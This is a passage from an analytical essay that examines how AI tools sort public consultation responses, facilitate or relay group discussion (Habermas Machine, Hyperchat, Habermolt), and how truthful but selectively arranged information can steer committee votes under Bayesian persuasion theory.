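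The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, reports that 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. Consult helped to identify themes in answers to open questions, while policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation divided the work similarly. This makes sense because long submissions contain more evidence, but it means losses from AI sorting fall mainly on members of the public.

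The Commission's published summary also shows how a list of themes can leave views out. Asked what they most wanted from the water system, 361 people answered "other" and explained their answer. The summary lists the top five themes in their explanations, from nationalisation (19 per cent) to regulation and accountability (9 per cent). The five percentages add up to 65, so about a third of the explanations, or more, mention none of these themes. The summary's writers, not the AI, decided how many themes to list. A theme such as "regulation and accountability" can also hide a disagreement, because it can include both people who want stricter regulators and people who want fewer rules.

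The government tested Consult's sorting against that of two groups of experts. Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. Consult had an advantage in this comparison because it could match either group. If agreement means choosing the same themes, the figures imply that Consult matched a single group between 61 and 69 per cent of the time, on average, which is still more often than the groups matched each other.

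The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger test, on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits. In its main phase, reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to 70,738 answers and changed any they thought wrong. They left the themes unchanged for 73 per cent of the answers. In a separate phase, two reviewers independently checked the same 17,000 answers and agreed exactly on the themes for 65 per cent.

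The evaluation concludes that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other. But they all started from Consult's answers, so this result was likely whatever the tool's quality. If two reviewers each changed 27 per cent of the answers at random, they would both leave about 53 per cent alone and rarely match on the rest. Each would then agree with Consult far more often than with the other reviewer. Automation bias may also have contributed, as half the checks took 19 seconds or less. However, reviewers didn't approve everything. In the first phase for answers from a related campaign, they agreed poorly with each other and with Consult, though agreement improved greatly in the next phase.

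Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so they found about three omissions for every theme they thought Consult had wrongly assigned. These changes moved the common themes by only half a place in the ranking on average. The evaluation left out themes found in fewer than 5 per cent of answers, because small changes in the numbers can move rare themes many places. This is a sensible way to test a ranking, but it does not show whether minority views were lost.

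Reviewers also marked 4.5 per cent of answers, or about 3,200, as containing a point that was not on the list. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as a sign that the list missed no common theme. The share was almost the same for people with and without a disability (4.41 and 4.39 per cent). But a policy team that reads only the counts of listed themes would not learn what the unlisted points were.

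### A blind test at the Department for Transport

A test better measures what the AI misses when human analysts do not see its answers first. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports such a test. The tool runs on Google's Gemini models and works much like Consult, except that it uses majority votes on themes. It also shuffles the responses before each search for themes, so that the same ones are not always in the middle. The Alan Turing Institute, a research body, helped to build the tool as well as evaluate it, so the test was not independent.

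Human analysts had found 165 themes in 9,100 answers to 11 questions. Working separately, the tool found 124 of them, or 75 per cent, with a range of 57 to 85 per cent across questions. In live consultations, where officials saw the AI's themes before settling on a final list, 90 per cent of the themes on that list came from the AI. Improved models and different questions may explain part of the difference. But officials who start from a list may also fail to add themes that the AI missed, and the Department for Transport acknowledges this risk of anchoring.

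The tool can assign only themes that are on the list, so a missing theme affects every later step. The evaluation cites earlier research in which a model agreed with human analysts much less when it had to find the themes itself before assigning them. When people supplied the list, the tool tended to assign too many themes rather than too few, the reverse of what Consult's reviewers found. It identified 90 per cent of the themes that analysts had assigned to each response, but only 71 per cent of its assignments matched theirs. Officials described some errors as reading "too much between the lines". Occasionally the tool also mistook a response's sentiment, which is the second kind of loss.

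To find missing themes, officials read a random sample of the responses. In the evaluation's example, reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives about 95 per cent confidence of seeing every main theme, if each occurs in at least 5 per cent of them. A view held by 1 per cent, or 50 people, has a 30 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. The tool therefore also searches all the responses for what the department calls "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy, and officials kept 749 such themes in the live consultations. This search helps protect minority views, but the blind test did not separately measure how many rare points it missed.

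### Disagreement, individual cases and filtering

A report can leave out disagreements even when AI has sorted the responses accurately. The law professor Michael Geist criticised the result of Canada's consultation on AI strategy as an "illusion of consensus", and he could be right even if the innovation department met its 90 per cent target for categorising responses. If a model put every comment about copyright under "copyright", checking the categories would reveal no mistakes, but a report could still say that Canadians consider copyright important without mentioning that some want stronger protection from AI companies and others want weaker protection.

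A few misread responses to a consultation hardly change the ranking of themes, but an error in a summary about one person can affect the decision on their case. Britain's Home Office has used AI to summarise interviews with people seeking asylum, and 45 of the 203 summaries checked (22 per cent) reportedly failed. Mistakes in these summaries cannot cancel out, because each summary informs a different decision. An official who reads the whole interview can still catch the error, but then the summary saves little time.

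Filtering can have a much larger effect than any summary. A 2026 study from Edinburgh estimates that 76 per cent of the 118,756 responses to a consultation on vaping were fraudulent. That is about 90,000, or three for every genuine response, so leaving them in could have reversed the apparent result. Filters also make mistakes. If one caught all the fraud but also removed 5 per cent of the roughly 28,500 genuine responses, more than 1,400 people's views would be left out, and nobody who read only the remaining responses would know.

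Campaigns raise a related problem, because identical letters can come from different people who really hold the same view. The Independent Water Commission received 970 responses based on a single template from the environmental group WildFish. It described the campaign in a separate section, rather than counting the responses as 970 opinions or as one, so readers could see the number and decide how much weight to give it.

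### How human readers compare

A defender of using AI this way could concede that it loses some of the evidence but argue that human readers would lose at least as much. The two studies of summaries don't test this, because neither compared the AI's summaries with ones written by people. An official might have neglected minorities or middle speakers just as much.

For sorting, the Department for Transport's blind test comes close to a direct comparison of accuracy. For eight of the questions, three trained crowd workers had each assigned themes to every answer, and the researchers treated the majority's choice as correct. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two sorters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Its average values were:

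| Agreement with the majority | One crowd worker | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| First five questions | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Other three questions | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The tool did about as well as one crowd worker, even though each worker's own vote counted towards the majority. Specialists may be harder to match. On another question, agreement between two of the department's researchers had a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.60 between the tool and the researchers. This comparison used only 50 responses, so the difference is uncertain.

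Human analysts also overlook themes. In the blind test, half of the themes the AI proposed matched nothing on the human lists. Some may have been trivial or invented, but others may have been real points that the analysts missed. The evaluation measured how many human themes the AI missed, but it did not check which of the AI's extra themes were genuine, so the number that the analysts missed is unknown.

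Without AI, analysts of a large consultation sometimes read only a sample, which may miss a rare view. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends that they draw up their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. A view held by 1 per cent of respondents has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing among 100 responses and a 13 per cent chance of not appearing among 200. An AI that goes through every response has a chance of finding such a view. Scottish officials did read all of the roughly 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures, the first live consultation to use the AI tool Consult. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reports that the government found the differences between their sorting and the AI's had a "negligible" effect on the ranking of themes. But the government is adopting the tool to save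 75,000 days of analysis a year, and it can do so only if officials stop reading every response themselves.

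## AI agents that take part in the discussion

The strongest case for giving AI a part in the discussion itself is that it could help members share what they know. A summary can contain only what somebody wrote down, but committee members also know things that appear in no document, or in one that only a single member has read. Groups are bad at bringing such knowledge into a discussion. An AI that helped them do so would add to their judgement instead of replacing it.

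### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists study this problem with the hidden profile test, in which the best option becomes visible only if members pool facts that each holds alone. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give a small example. Four people must decide where to send residents during a flood. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each person also knows one more thing:

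- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has stopped the truck.

None of these facts rules out a town by itself. Together they show that the bridge will flood and the truck is blocking the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. If the four voted straight away, they would probably all choose a wrong town, and adding voters with the same shared facts would not help.

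Groups tend to fail such tests even when they talk, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of five members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all five know will come up 83 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one knows will come up 30 per cent of the time. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern when they filmed teams of students choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. Teams without AI mentioned 58 per cent of the facts that everyone had, but only 39 per cent of those that a single member had.

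People also bring preferences to the meeting and negotiate over them instead of pooling what they know. Of the 25 teams without AI, 23 chose someone whom at least one member had favoured beforehand. And people give more weight to facts that others can confirm, so a fact that only one person knew counts for less even after they share it.

### A facilitator without facts of its own

A facilitator agent is an AI that takes part in a group's discussion to prompt, summarise or organise it. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested whether one could bring out the missing facts. They recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups. In each group, five people had ten minutes in a chat room to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. Adding a point for every favourable fact and subtracting one for every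 unfavourable fact gives these scores:

| | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| The facts any one member had | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Some groups had no help, and some saw a written reminder to share everything they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o (2024). Neither facilitator had any information about the cities. Both had instructions to make sure that everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

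Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. One likely reason is that GPT-4o called on quiet members. It addressed someone directly in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators. But the extra facts did not lead to better decisions:

| Share of groups | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
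|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one. A rough calculation from the group numbers puts the effect of GPT-4o on the share of groups choosing Eldoron between a fall of 23 percentage points and a rise of 6.

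The gap between those two rows is more informative than the differences within them. In 63 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o, the members had mentioned enough facts for a simple tally to favour Eldoron, yet only 23 per cent chose it. Every member had started with a brief that favoured Myloria, and facts about Myloria were more strongly associated with the groups' choices than facts about Eldoron. Someone might reasonably depart from a tally by giving transport more weight than humidity, but that would not explain why the groups leaned towards the city that each member had liked at the start.

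By contrast, the language model that guided discussions in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* helped groups reach a correct consensus more often. A facilitator's value may therefore depend on the task and on whether it helps members weigh facts as well as collect them. GPT-4o did not favour any city and left the choice to the group. A facilitator that favours an outcome could be more dangerous, and researchers have examined this possibility with groups allocating money to charities.

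### An AI with facts of its own

Zercher and colleagues made the AI a member of the team. Their 215 students formed 81 teams and had up to 30 minutes to choose the pilot. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the other three each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Everyone knew all of Gamma's weaknesses but only one of the strengths. For the other candidates, everyone knew all the strengths, but the weaknesses were spread among the members.

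The AI was a chatbot called Alex, which ran on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. In some teams, the researchers gave it all the facts. In others, it replaced one of the three people and had only that person's share of the facts, which led it to recommend a wrong candidate.

| Team | Alex's recommendation | Teams that chose Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | None | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Three people and Alex with all the facts | Gamma | 19 of 28 (68%) |
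| Two people and Alex with a third of the briefs | A wrong candidate | 8 of 28 (29%) |

A random choice would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The fully informed Alex therefore made a large difference, and each fact it had was already known to at least one person in the team. This is good evidence that an AI can help a group use its own knowledge. Of these teams, 36 per cent rejected a candidate whom two of their three members had favoured beforehand.

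However, the researchers had put all the facts into Alex's instructions. A real committee would first have to get them from its members, which is the hard part. Alex also gave a recommendation with the facts, so the experiment cannot show whether the teams weighed the evidence better or just followed good advice. A team that just followed advice would have been as ready to follow bad advice from an AI that sounded equally well informed.

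The teams with the partly informed Alex provide a partial test of that. They trusted Alex less, questioned its answers more often and, in the 22 teams with usable recordings, rejected its recommendation 59 per cent of the time. Yet their correction rate was only 29 per cent, because many of them replaced one wrong candidate with another. When there are more than two options, a group can reject the AI's recommendation and still choose wrongly. These teams also discussed Alex's private facts at length, and more than other members' private facts, but did not benefit from doing so. Zercher and colleagues suggest that nobody could confirm those facts, so the teams doubted them and returned to their earlier preferences.

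### Groups made up only of AI agents

If AI agents were good at pooling facts, members could each tell an agent what they knew and let the agents talk. HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks by Li and colleagues, tests how well agents do this. Across 15 models, groups of AI agents were right an average of 30.1 per cent of the time when each agent had part of the information, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent that had all of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did best, at 67.1 per cent. Versions of GPT-5 (2025) were strong alone but did no better in groups than some smaller models.

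On three of the tasks, including the flood, the researchers also tested people:

| Share of correct answers | People | GPT-4.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| With their own facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| With their own facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at drawing a conclusion from all the facts, but worse at finding them through discussion. When each agent had to list everything it knew in the first round, accuracy rose to 96.7 per cent. Telling the agents to share all their information raised it only to 46.7 per cent. Adding a "secretary" agent lowered accuracy to 10 per cent. This agent summarised what the others had said in each round, so it couldn't supply facts that nobody had mentioned.

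One agent instructed to disagree raised accuracy to 49.2 per cent, but with two such agents accuracy was only 34.2 per cent. Discussion added an average of 35 percentage points to the accuracy of groups of three and less than one point to that of groups of seven, though the larger groups worked on different tasks.

The benchmark is somewhat harder than necessary because the agents did not know that the others had different facts. Telling them this raised GPT-4.1's score to 36.7 per cent. Newer models have also replaced those tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead shows that failure is not inevitable. But the result is still a reason for caution about designs in which AI agents conduct the discussion.

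### The Habermas Machine

Other designs keep the people and put an AI between them. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it at Google DeepMind to write statements that people with different views can endorse. It works in small groups of up to five people, who do not talk to one another:

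1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many possible group statements, for example 32, from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule, as if the members had held an election, and selects the leading statements.
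5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the winner goes back to them for written criticism.
6. The machine writes and selects revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

Tessler and colleagues report that, in experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of people acting as mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. They also report that members' views on the question moved closer together after they used the machine, but not after they only read one another's opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later paper by members of the same team, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

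Ordinary AI summaries tend to under-represent unusual opinions, but the Habermas Machine's first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers. Its revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight, probably because people who felt left out had the most to criticise in the first statements.

The voting rule in step 4 matters as much as the models. A predecessor of the machine predicted how much each member would like a statement, and its designers compared several rules for combining the predictions. Suppose one statement would get 9 out of 10 from four members and 1 from the fifth, while another would get 6 from all five. A rule that maximises the total picks the first statement, and a rule that protects the least satisfied member picks the second. Members who see only the winner cannot tell that another rule would have picked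 a different statement.

The machine also looks for statements that people will endorse, even if they are false. If all five members wrongly believe that most shopkeepers support closing the high street, a statement that repeats the mistake could win every vote. The designers deliberately left information quality out of the original system. Members also cannot question one another, so a fact that only one member knows reaches the others only if that member writes it down and the machine keeps it. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should instead strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

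Still, members keep a good deal of control. They write the opinions, read the result, criticise it and vote, so they can tell if their own view is missing. This safeguard weakens as the group grows. The designers acknowledge that people already find it hard to tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions includes opinions that nobody expressed. They also warn that seeking wide endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements, and that participants might misreport their views to sway the outcome.

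The proposed solution is to work in layers. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect every layer, but they would have written only for the first. A view held by one person at each table could also be left out of all 100 tables' statements.

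### Hyperchat AI

Hyperchat AI, developed by the company Unanimous AI, lets people talk only in small groups, because conversation breaks down when many people take part. *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2025) describes how it divides, for example, 100 people into 14 chat rooms of about seven. Each room has a relay agent, an AI that carries points from one subgroup's discussion to another's.

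Suppose the 100 people are discussing whether to close the high street. In one room, a shopkeeper says her deliveries arrive before eight, so a closure from nine would not hurt her. The room's relay agent condenses this into a point. Software called the matching engine keeps a record of the ideas and arguments in every room and looks for rooms that have not considered the point. It finds one where everybody assumes closing the street would stop deliveries. That room's relay agent waits for a suitable moment and raises the point in its own words, as another member of the conversation might. The same process runs in all 14 rooms at once.

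Relay agents are not supposed to add their own opinions or facts. If the organisers want the AI to contribute facts, they can add a separate agent for that, so that participants know which points came from people. The company also argues that the design limits the influence of loud or senior people, because each of them can speak in only one room.

In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of about 35 people, split into seven Hyperchat rooms of five, correctly answered 80.5 per cent of questions from a standard intelligence test. People working alone averaged 45.7 per cent. The researchers also simulated a vote by drawing individual answer sheets at random, sorting them into small groups and taking the most popular answer within and then across the groups. This vote was right 64.1 per cent of the time, and the researchers conclude that Hyperchat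 adds something beyond the wisdom of crowds.

That is a fair conclusion, but the relay agents may not have caused the gain. The people in the simulated vote had never talked to anyone, and discussion alone can bring a large gain, as it does on the Wason card task. To measure what relaying adds, the researchers would have to hold discussions in the same small rooms with the relay agents switched off.

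Other tests of Hyperchat leave the same question open:

- About 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar with an average error of 12 per cent. The error was 55 per cent for the average individual and 25 per cent for the combined survey answers.
- Groups that picked players for a fantasy football contest did better than 66 per cent of people who answered a survey, as Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, report.
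- Groups of basketball fans were right about 31 of 50 games against the bookmakers' point spread, where guessing would get about 25. Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, call this impressive, but someone who guessed would do as well about 6 per cent of the time.

All of these studies have authors from Unanimous AI, which sells the platform, and some also have authors from Carnegie Mellon University. The results may still be correct, but an independent team should repeat the intelligence test with the missing comparison before anyone attributes the gain to relaying.

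In the intelligence test, software inferred each group's answer from the chat, with no vote at the end. It judged how strongly people supported each of the eight possible answers and took the one with the most support. The third premise of the defence, that whoever votes last decides, does not apply when an AI infers the vote. An operator could easily fix this by adding a ballot.

### Who could notice a distortion

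Rosenberg and colleagues write that Hyperchat keeps human values, morals, sensibilities and interests "inherently in the loop", and a Big Think article by the developer makes a similar claim. The claim is true in that people supply the opinions, but whether the outcome reflects those opinions depends on what the agents relay and how they word it.

Relaying has to be selective. If the groups in 14 rooms each make ten distinct points, each group could hear 130 points from the other rooms. At one relayed point a minute, a ten-minute discussion has time for ten. The matching engine selects these, usually for how strongly they challenge what the group believes. Such challenges can stop a group from agreeing too soon, as the dissenting agent did in HiddenBench, but they can also give people a false picture of opinion outside their room. If 13 of the 14 groups favour the closure, each of those 13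 may hear mostly objections to it.

Relay agents also adjust their language to convey how strongly people in other rooms feel. A resident who says she is "a bit worried" about ambulances may be one of several worried people in her room, and the agent has to decide whether to report a doubt or a serious concern. The agent speaks as an equal member of the conversation, and Rosenberg and colleagues say they take care not to present it as an authority. Even so, a consistent bias in the matching engine or the relay agents would affect all 14 rooms, while a loud participant can influence only one.

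Participants cannot easily notice such a bias. The resident knows what she meant, but she is not in the room where the agent repeats it, and the people in that room never heard her say it. With the Habermas Machine, by contrast, the author of an opinion reads the statement that is supposed to reflect it. A rapporteur from a breakout group can also distort what people said, but those people are usually present and can object.

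The operator could notice, because Hyperchat stores what people say and can produce a record of how a decision came about. If participants could see which of their points the agents had passed on, and in what words, they could do some of the checking themselves. Keeping human values in the loop would then depend on people checking, since the design doesn't guarantee it.

### Habermolt and the absent participant

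In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) study Habermolt, a public website they built where people do not have to attend discussions at all. An AI agent interviews a user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that its notes are sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may propose one itself. The software combines the agents' rankings and updates the winning statement whenever something changes. Users can edit any of this at any time, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them.

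The table compares how much each design leaves to people:

| Design | Who expresses members' views | Who chooses what other members hear | Who settles the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o facilitator | Members | Mostly members | Members |
| Habermas Machine | Members | AI | Members, from statements the AI selected |
| Hyperchat AI in the intelligence test | Members | Members within a room, AI between rooms | AI, from what members said |
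| Habermolt, when agents act alone | AI | AI | AI |

At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents, and they had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar (0.747). Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

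These figures suggest that the agents filled gaps in their notes with the language model's default view of the topic. They do not prove it, because only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete one may already have more distinctive views. If this explanation is right, a vote among such agents has the same weakness as a vote in a committee whose members all copy one AI. The model's view would be counted many times, and the result would look like agreement among users.

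Users can correct their agents as a safeguard, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, but many probably never looked, since the agents work when their users are away. Correcting an agent's notes also affects only its future opinions, so the user has to find and fix the old ones individually, which is more work if the agent has been busy. Low and colleagues warn that the people affected may not notice this kind of misrepresentation.

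The study also tested whether a winning statement can be both widely acceptable and useful to a policymaker. According to two AI judges, none of the ten methods tested did best on both counts. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents' opinions, but they were rather vague. Asking a single model to be specific produced the most usable statements, but these represented the agents less well. It is easier to agree on a general aim, such as a livelier high street, than on a specific measure, such as closing the street to cars from nine o'clock.

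A group using Habermolt keeps its formal power because users can rewrite or withdraw an opinion. But the group's own judgement enters only as far as members tell their agents what they think and later check what the agents did with it. Even perfectly faithful agents would leave something out, because people deliberate partly to find out whether they are wrong, and Low and colleagues note that their system hands most of that process to the agents. For example, a resident who favours closing the high street might change her mind on learning that forty of her neighbours could no longer reach the doctor. On Habermolt, she might never learn this, because her agent would read about the neighbours in her place.

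## How truthful information can steer a vote

Most ways of bringing AI agents into a discussion still leave the vote to people. According to the third premise of the defence, that is enough, because whoever discusses and votes last decides. But a vote depends on what the voters believe, and somebody else may have chosen what they learn. Steering means changing a group's decision by arranging its information or discussion differently, without changing the facts. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, economists have worked out how far someone can steer others without lying.

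### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

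Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor does best by choosing tests that never clear a guilty defendant and clear only four in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results look like this:

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests point to guilt | 30 | 30 |
| Tests clear the defendant | 0 | 40 |

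Half of the 60 defendants in the first row are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of all defendants, even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. She also knows what the prosecutor wants and how the tests work, and she estimates the chance of guilt correctly every time using Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Yet she is right in 70 cases out of 100, no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

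The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief, because evidence that raises her suspicion of some defendants must lower it for others. He can only choose how to divide her suspicion among them. His tests leave her certain that 40 defendants are innocent and just suspicious enough to convict the other 60.

The theory assumes that the prosecutor cannot alter or hide a result once he has it. An official who writes a briefing after reading the letters would find it hard to guarantee something similar. An operator meets the condition by fixing the prompt before the letters arrive and passing on the output unedited. The operator could still steer the vote through the choice of prompt, even while handling the AI's output honestly.

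### One true report and three voters

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) applies the theory to groups. Its main example has three voters and a proposal that benefits only one of them. Suppose a council of three, one from each ward, votes on a tram line. One ward will get the stop, which is worth 1.1 to its councillor. The other two will get only roadworks, which are worth −1 to each of their councillors. Rejecting the line is worth 0 to everyone, and each ward is equally likely to get the stop.

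| | Stop in ward A | Stop in ward B | Stop in ward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Councillor B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| Councillor C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

If the councillors know nothing more, each expects (1.1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.3, and all three vote no. If they know where the stop will go, the two who would lose outvote the one who would gain.

An operator who wants the line built can get it approved with one true statement. She names one of the two wards that will not get the stop, choosing between them by coin toss. If she names ward C, councillors A and B each have an even chance of the stop and expect (1.1 − 1) / 2 = +0.05, so they vote yes. Councillor C votes no and is outvoted. If she names ward A or B instead, the councillors for the other two wards form the majority.

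The council therefore approves the line every time, which leaves each councillor 0.3 worse off on average than rejecting it would. Nobody said anything false, and every councillor reasoned correctly and voted freely. The council still makes the final decision, but that decision is the same wherever the stop goes, so it no longer responds to the facts.

Councillors with opposed interests may seem to make this too easy. However, Alonso and Câmara prove that a majority can lose even if all the voters would agree once they knew the truth. Suppose that closing the high street will either work, send traffic past the school or cost the shops their trade, with equal probability. The councillors all want the closure if it works and oppose it otherwise, but they dislike the two failures to different degrees:

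| | Closure works | Traffic passes the school | Shops lose trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | +1 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Councillor B | +1 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Councillor C | +1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Without a report, A and B vote no. The operator now truthfully rules out one of the two failures. If neither would happen, she again tosses a coin to choose which one to rule out. If she says that the shops will keep their trade, the closure has a one-third chance of working and a two-thirds chance of sending traffic past the school. Councillors A and C each expect about +0.07 and outvote B. If she says that traffic will stay away from the school, B and C outvote A. The closure always passes, and A and B lose an average of 0.47 each. With the full facts, the three would have voted unanimously in every case.

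### What a stricter voting rule changes

Requiring unanimity would stop the steering in the tram example, because no report could then get the line approved. The three payoffs add up to −0.9 wherever the stop goes, so whatever the councillors believe, at least one of them expects to lose and votes no.

More generally, Alonso and Câmara show that under unanimity the operator's report leaves no voter worse off, on average, than voting without it. If a proposal needs only *k* votes rather than all of them, at most *k* − 1 voters can gain from the report. If *k* voters gained, the operator could make the report slightly vaguer, keep their votes and win more often. So with a simple majority, only a minority can benefit from the report.

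Under unanimity, the operator can still steer the high street vote to some extent. She has to convince A and B at the same time, and can get the closure through at most about 61 per cent of the time. That includes every case in which the closure would work and about four in ten of those in which it would not. A and B then break even on average, and C also does better than under majority rule. The stricter rule helps because the operator has to provide a more informative report.

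A demanding voting rule can also block proposals that most members would want even with full information. And it protects only against an operator who wants change. An operator who prefers the status quo needs to persuade just one member to vote no under unanimity, compared with at least half the committee under majority rule.

A group could instead promise to reject any proposal that comes with an incomplete report, and then decide by majority. Alonso and Câmara note that where voters would agree on the facts, this would serve them better than unanimity, if they could keep the promise. But the promise is harder to keep than a voting rule, because most members will want to approve a proposal when a nearly complete report favours it.

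### Separate briefings

In these examples, everyone receives the same report. With AI, an operator can easily write a different one for each member, or members may each ask their own assistant. Castiglioni and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, show how much more influence an operator can have when members receive different reports.

The paper's example has seven voters. Applied to the tram line, each of the three wards now has two councillors, who gain 0.5 if their ward gets the stop and lose 1 if it doesn't. The seventh councillor gains 0.5 wherever the stop goes. The line needs four votes, so the operator must win over councillors from at least two wards. Each of the other six will vote yes only if the chance that their ward gets the stop is at least two-thirds. Two wards cannot both have a two-thirds chance, so no public report can get the line approved.

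With private messages, the line passes every time. The operator advises a yes vote to the two councillors whose ward will get the stop, to the seventh councillor, and to one of the other four, picked at random. A councillor receives this advice whenever their own ward gets the stop, and a quarter of the time when either of the others does. For a councillor who receives it, the chance that their ward gets the stop is therefore 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or two-thirds. Their expected payoff is then zero, and the theory assumes that undecided voters do what the operator wants. If the stop's benefit were slightly larger, they would prefer to vote yes. The line passes by four votes to three, with the fourth vote coming from the randomly picked councillor, whose ward doesn't get the stop.

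The councillors could defeat this scheme by sharing their messages. Both councillors from the winning ward have the advice, and no other ward has two who do, so seeing all the messages would reveal where the stop was going, and the line would fail by four votes to three. A councillor who sees only her own message cannot work this out by reasoning harder. As *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) explains, each voter belongs to several possible winning coalitions and cannot tell from her own message which one she is in.

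Even a partial exchange of messages between voters can help. *Persuading Communicating Voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2022) gives the example of a chief executive who wants a three-member board to hire a candidate, which takes two votes. The board thinks the candidate has a one-in-three chance of being good, and each member will vote to hire only if that chance is at least one half. The best public report gets the candidate hired two-thirds of the time, and sending each member a separate message raises this to five-sixths. If just two members show each other their messages, the figure falls back to two-thirds.

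In a larger group, a few such exchanges may not be enough. Kerman and Tenev find that when members share messages only within small circles, the chief executive can sometimes do as well as if nobody talked, and that an extra link between members can even help her. But if everyone sees every message, separate briefings give her no advantage over a public report.

Stricter voting rules also reduce the advantage. Kerman and Tenev cite a formula for groups whose members all want the same thing and don't compare notes. If *n* members each start with a one-in-three belief and the proposal needs *k* votes, the operator's best chance of success is (*n* + *k*) / 3*k*, up to a maximum of 1. For a board of nine, this gives:

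| Votes needed | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 93% |
| 6 of 9 | 83% |
| 7 of 9 | 76% |
| 9 of 9 | 67% |

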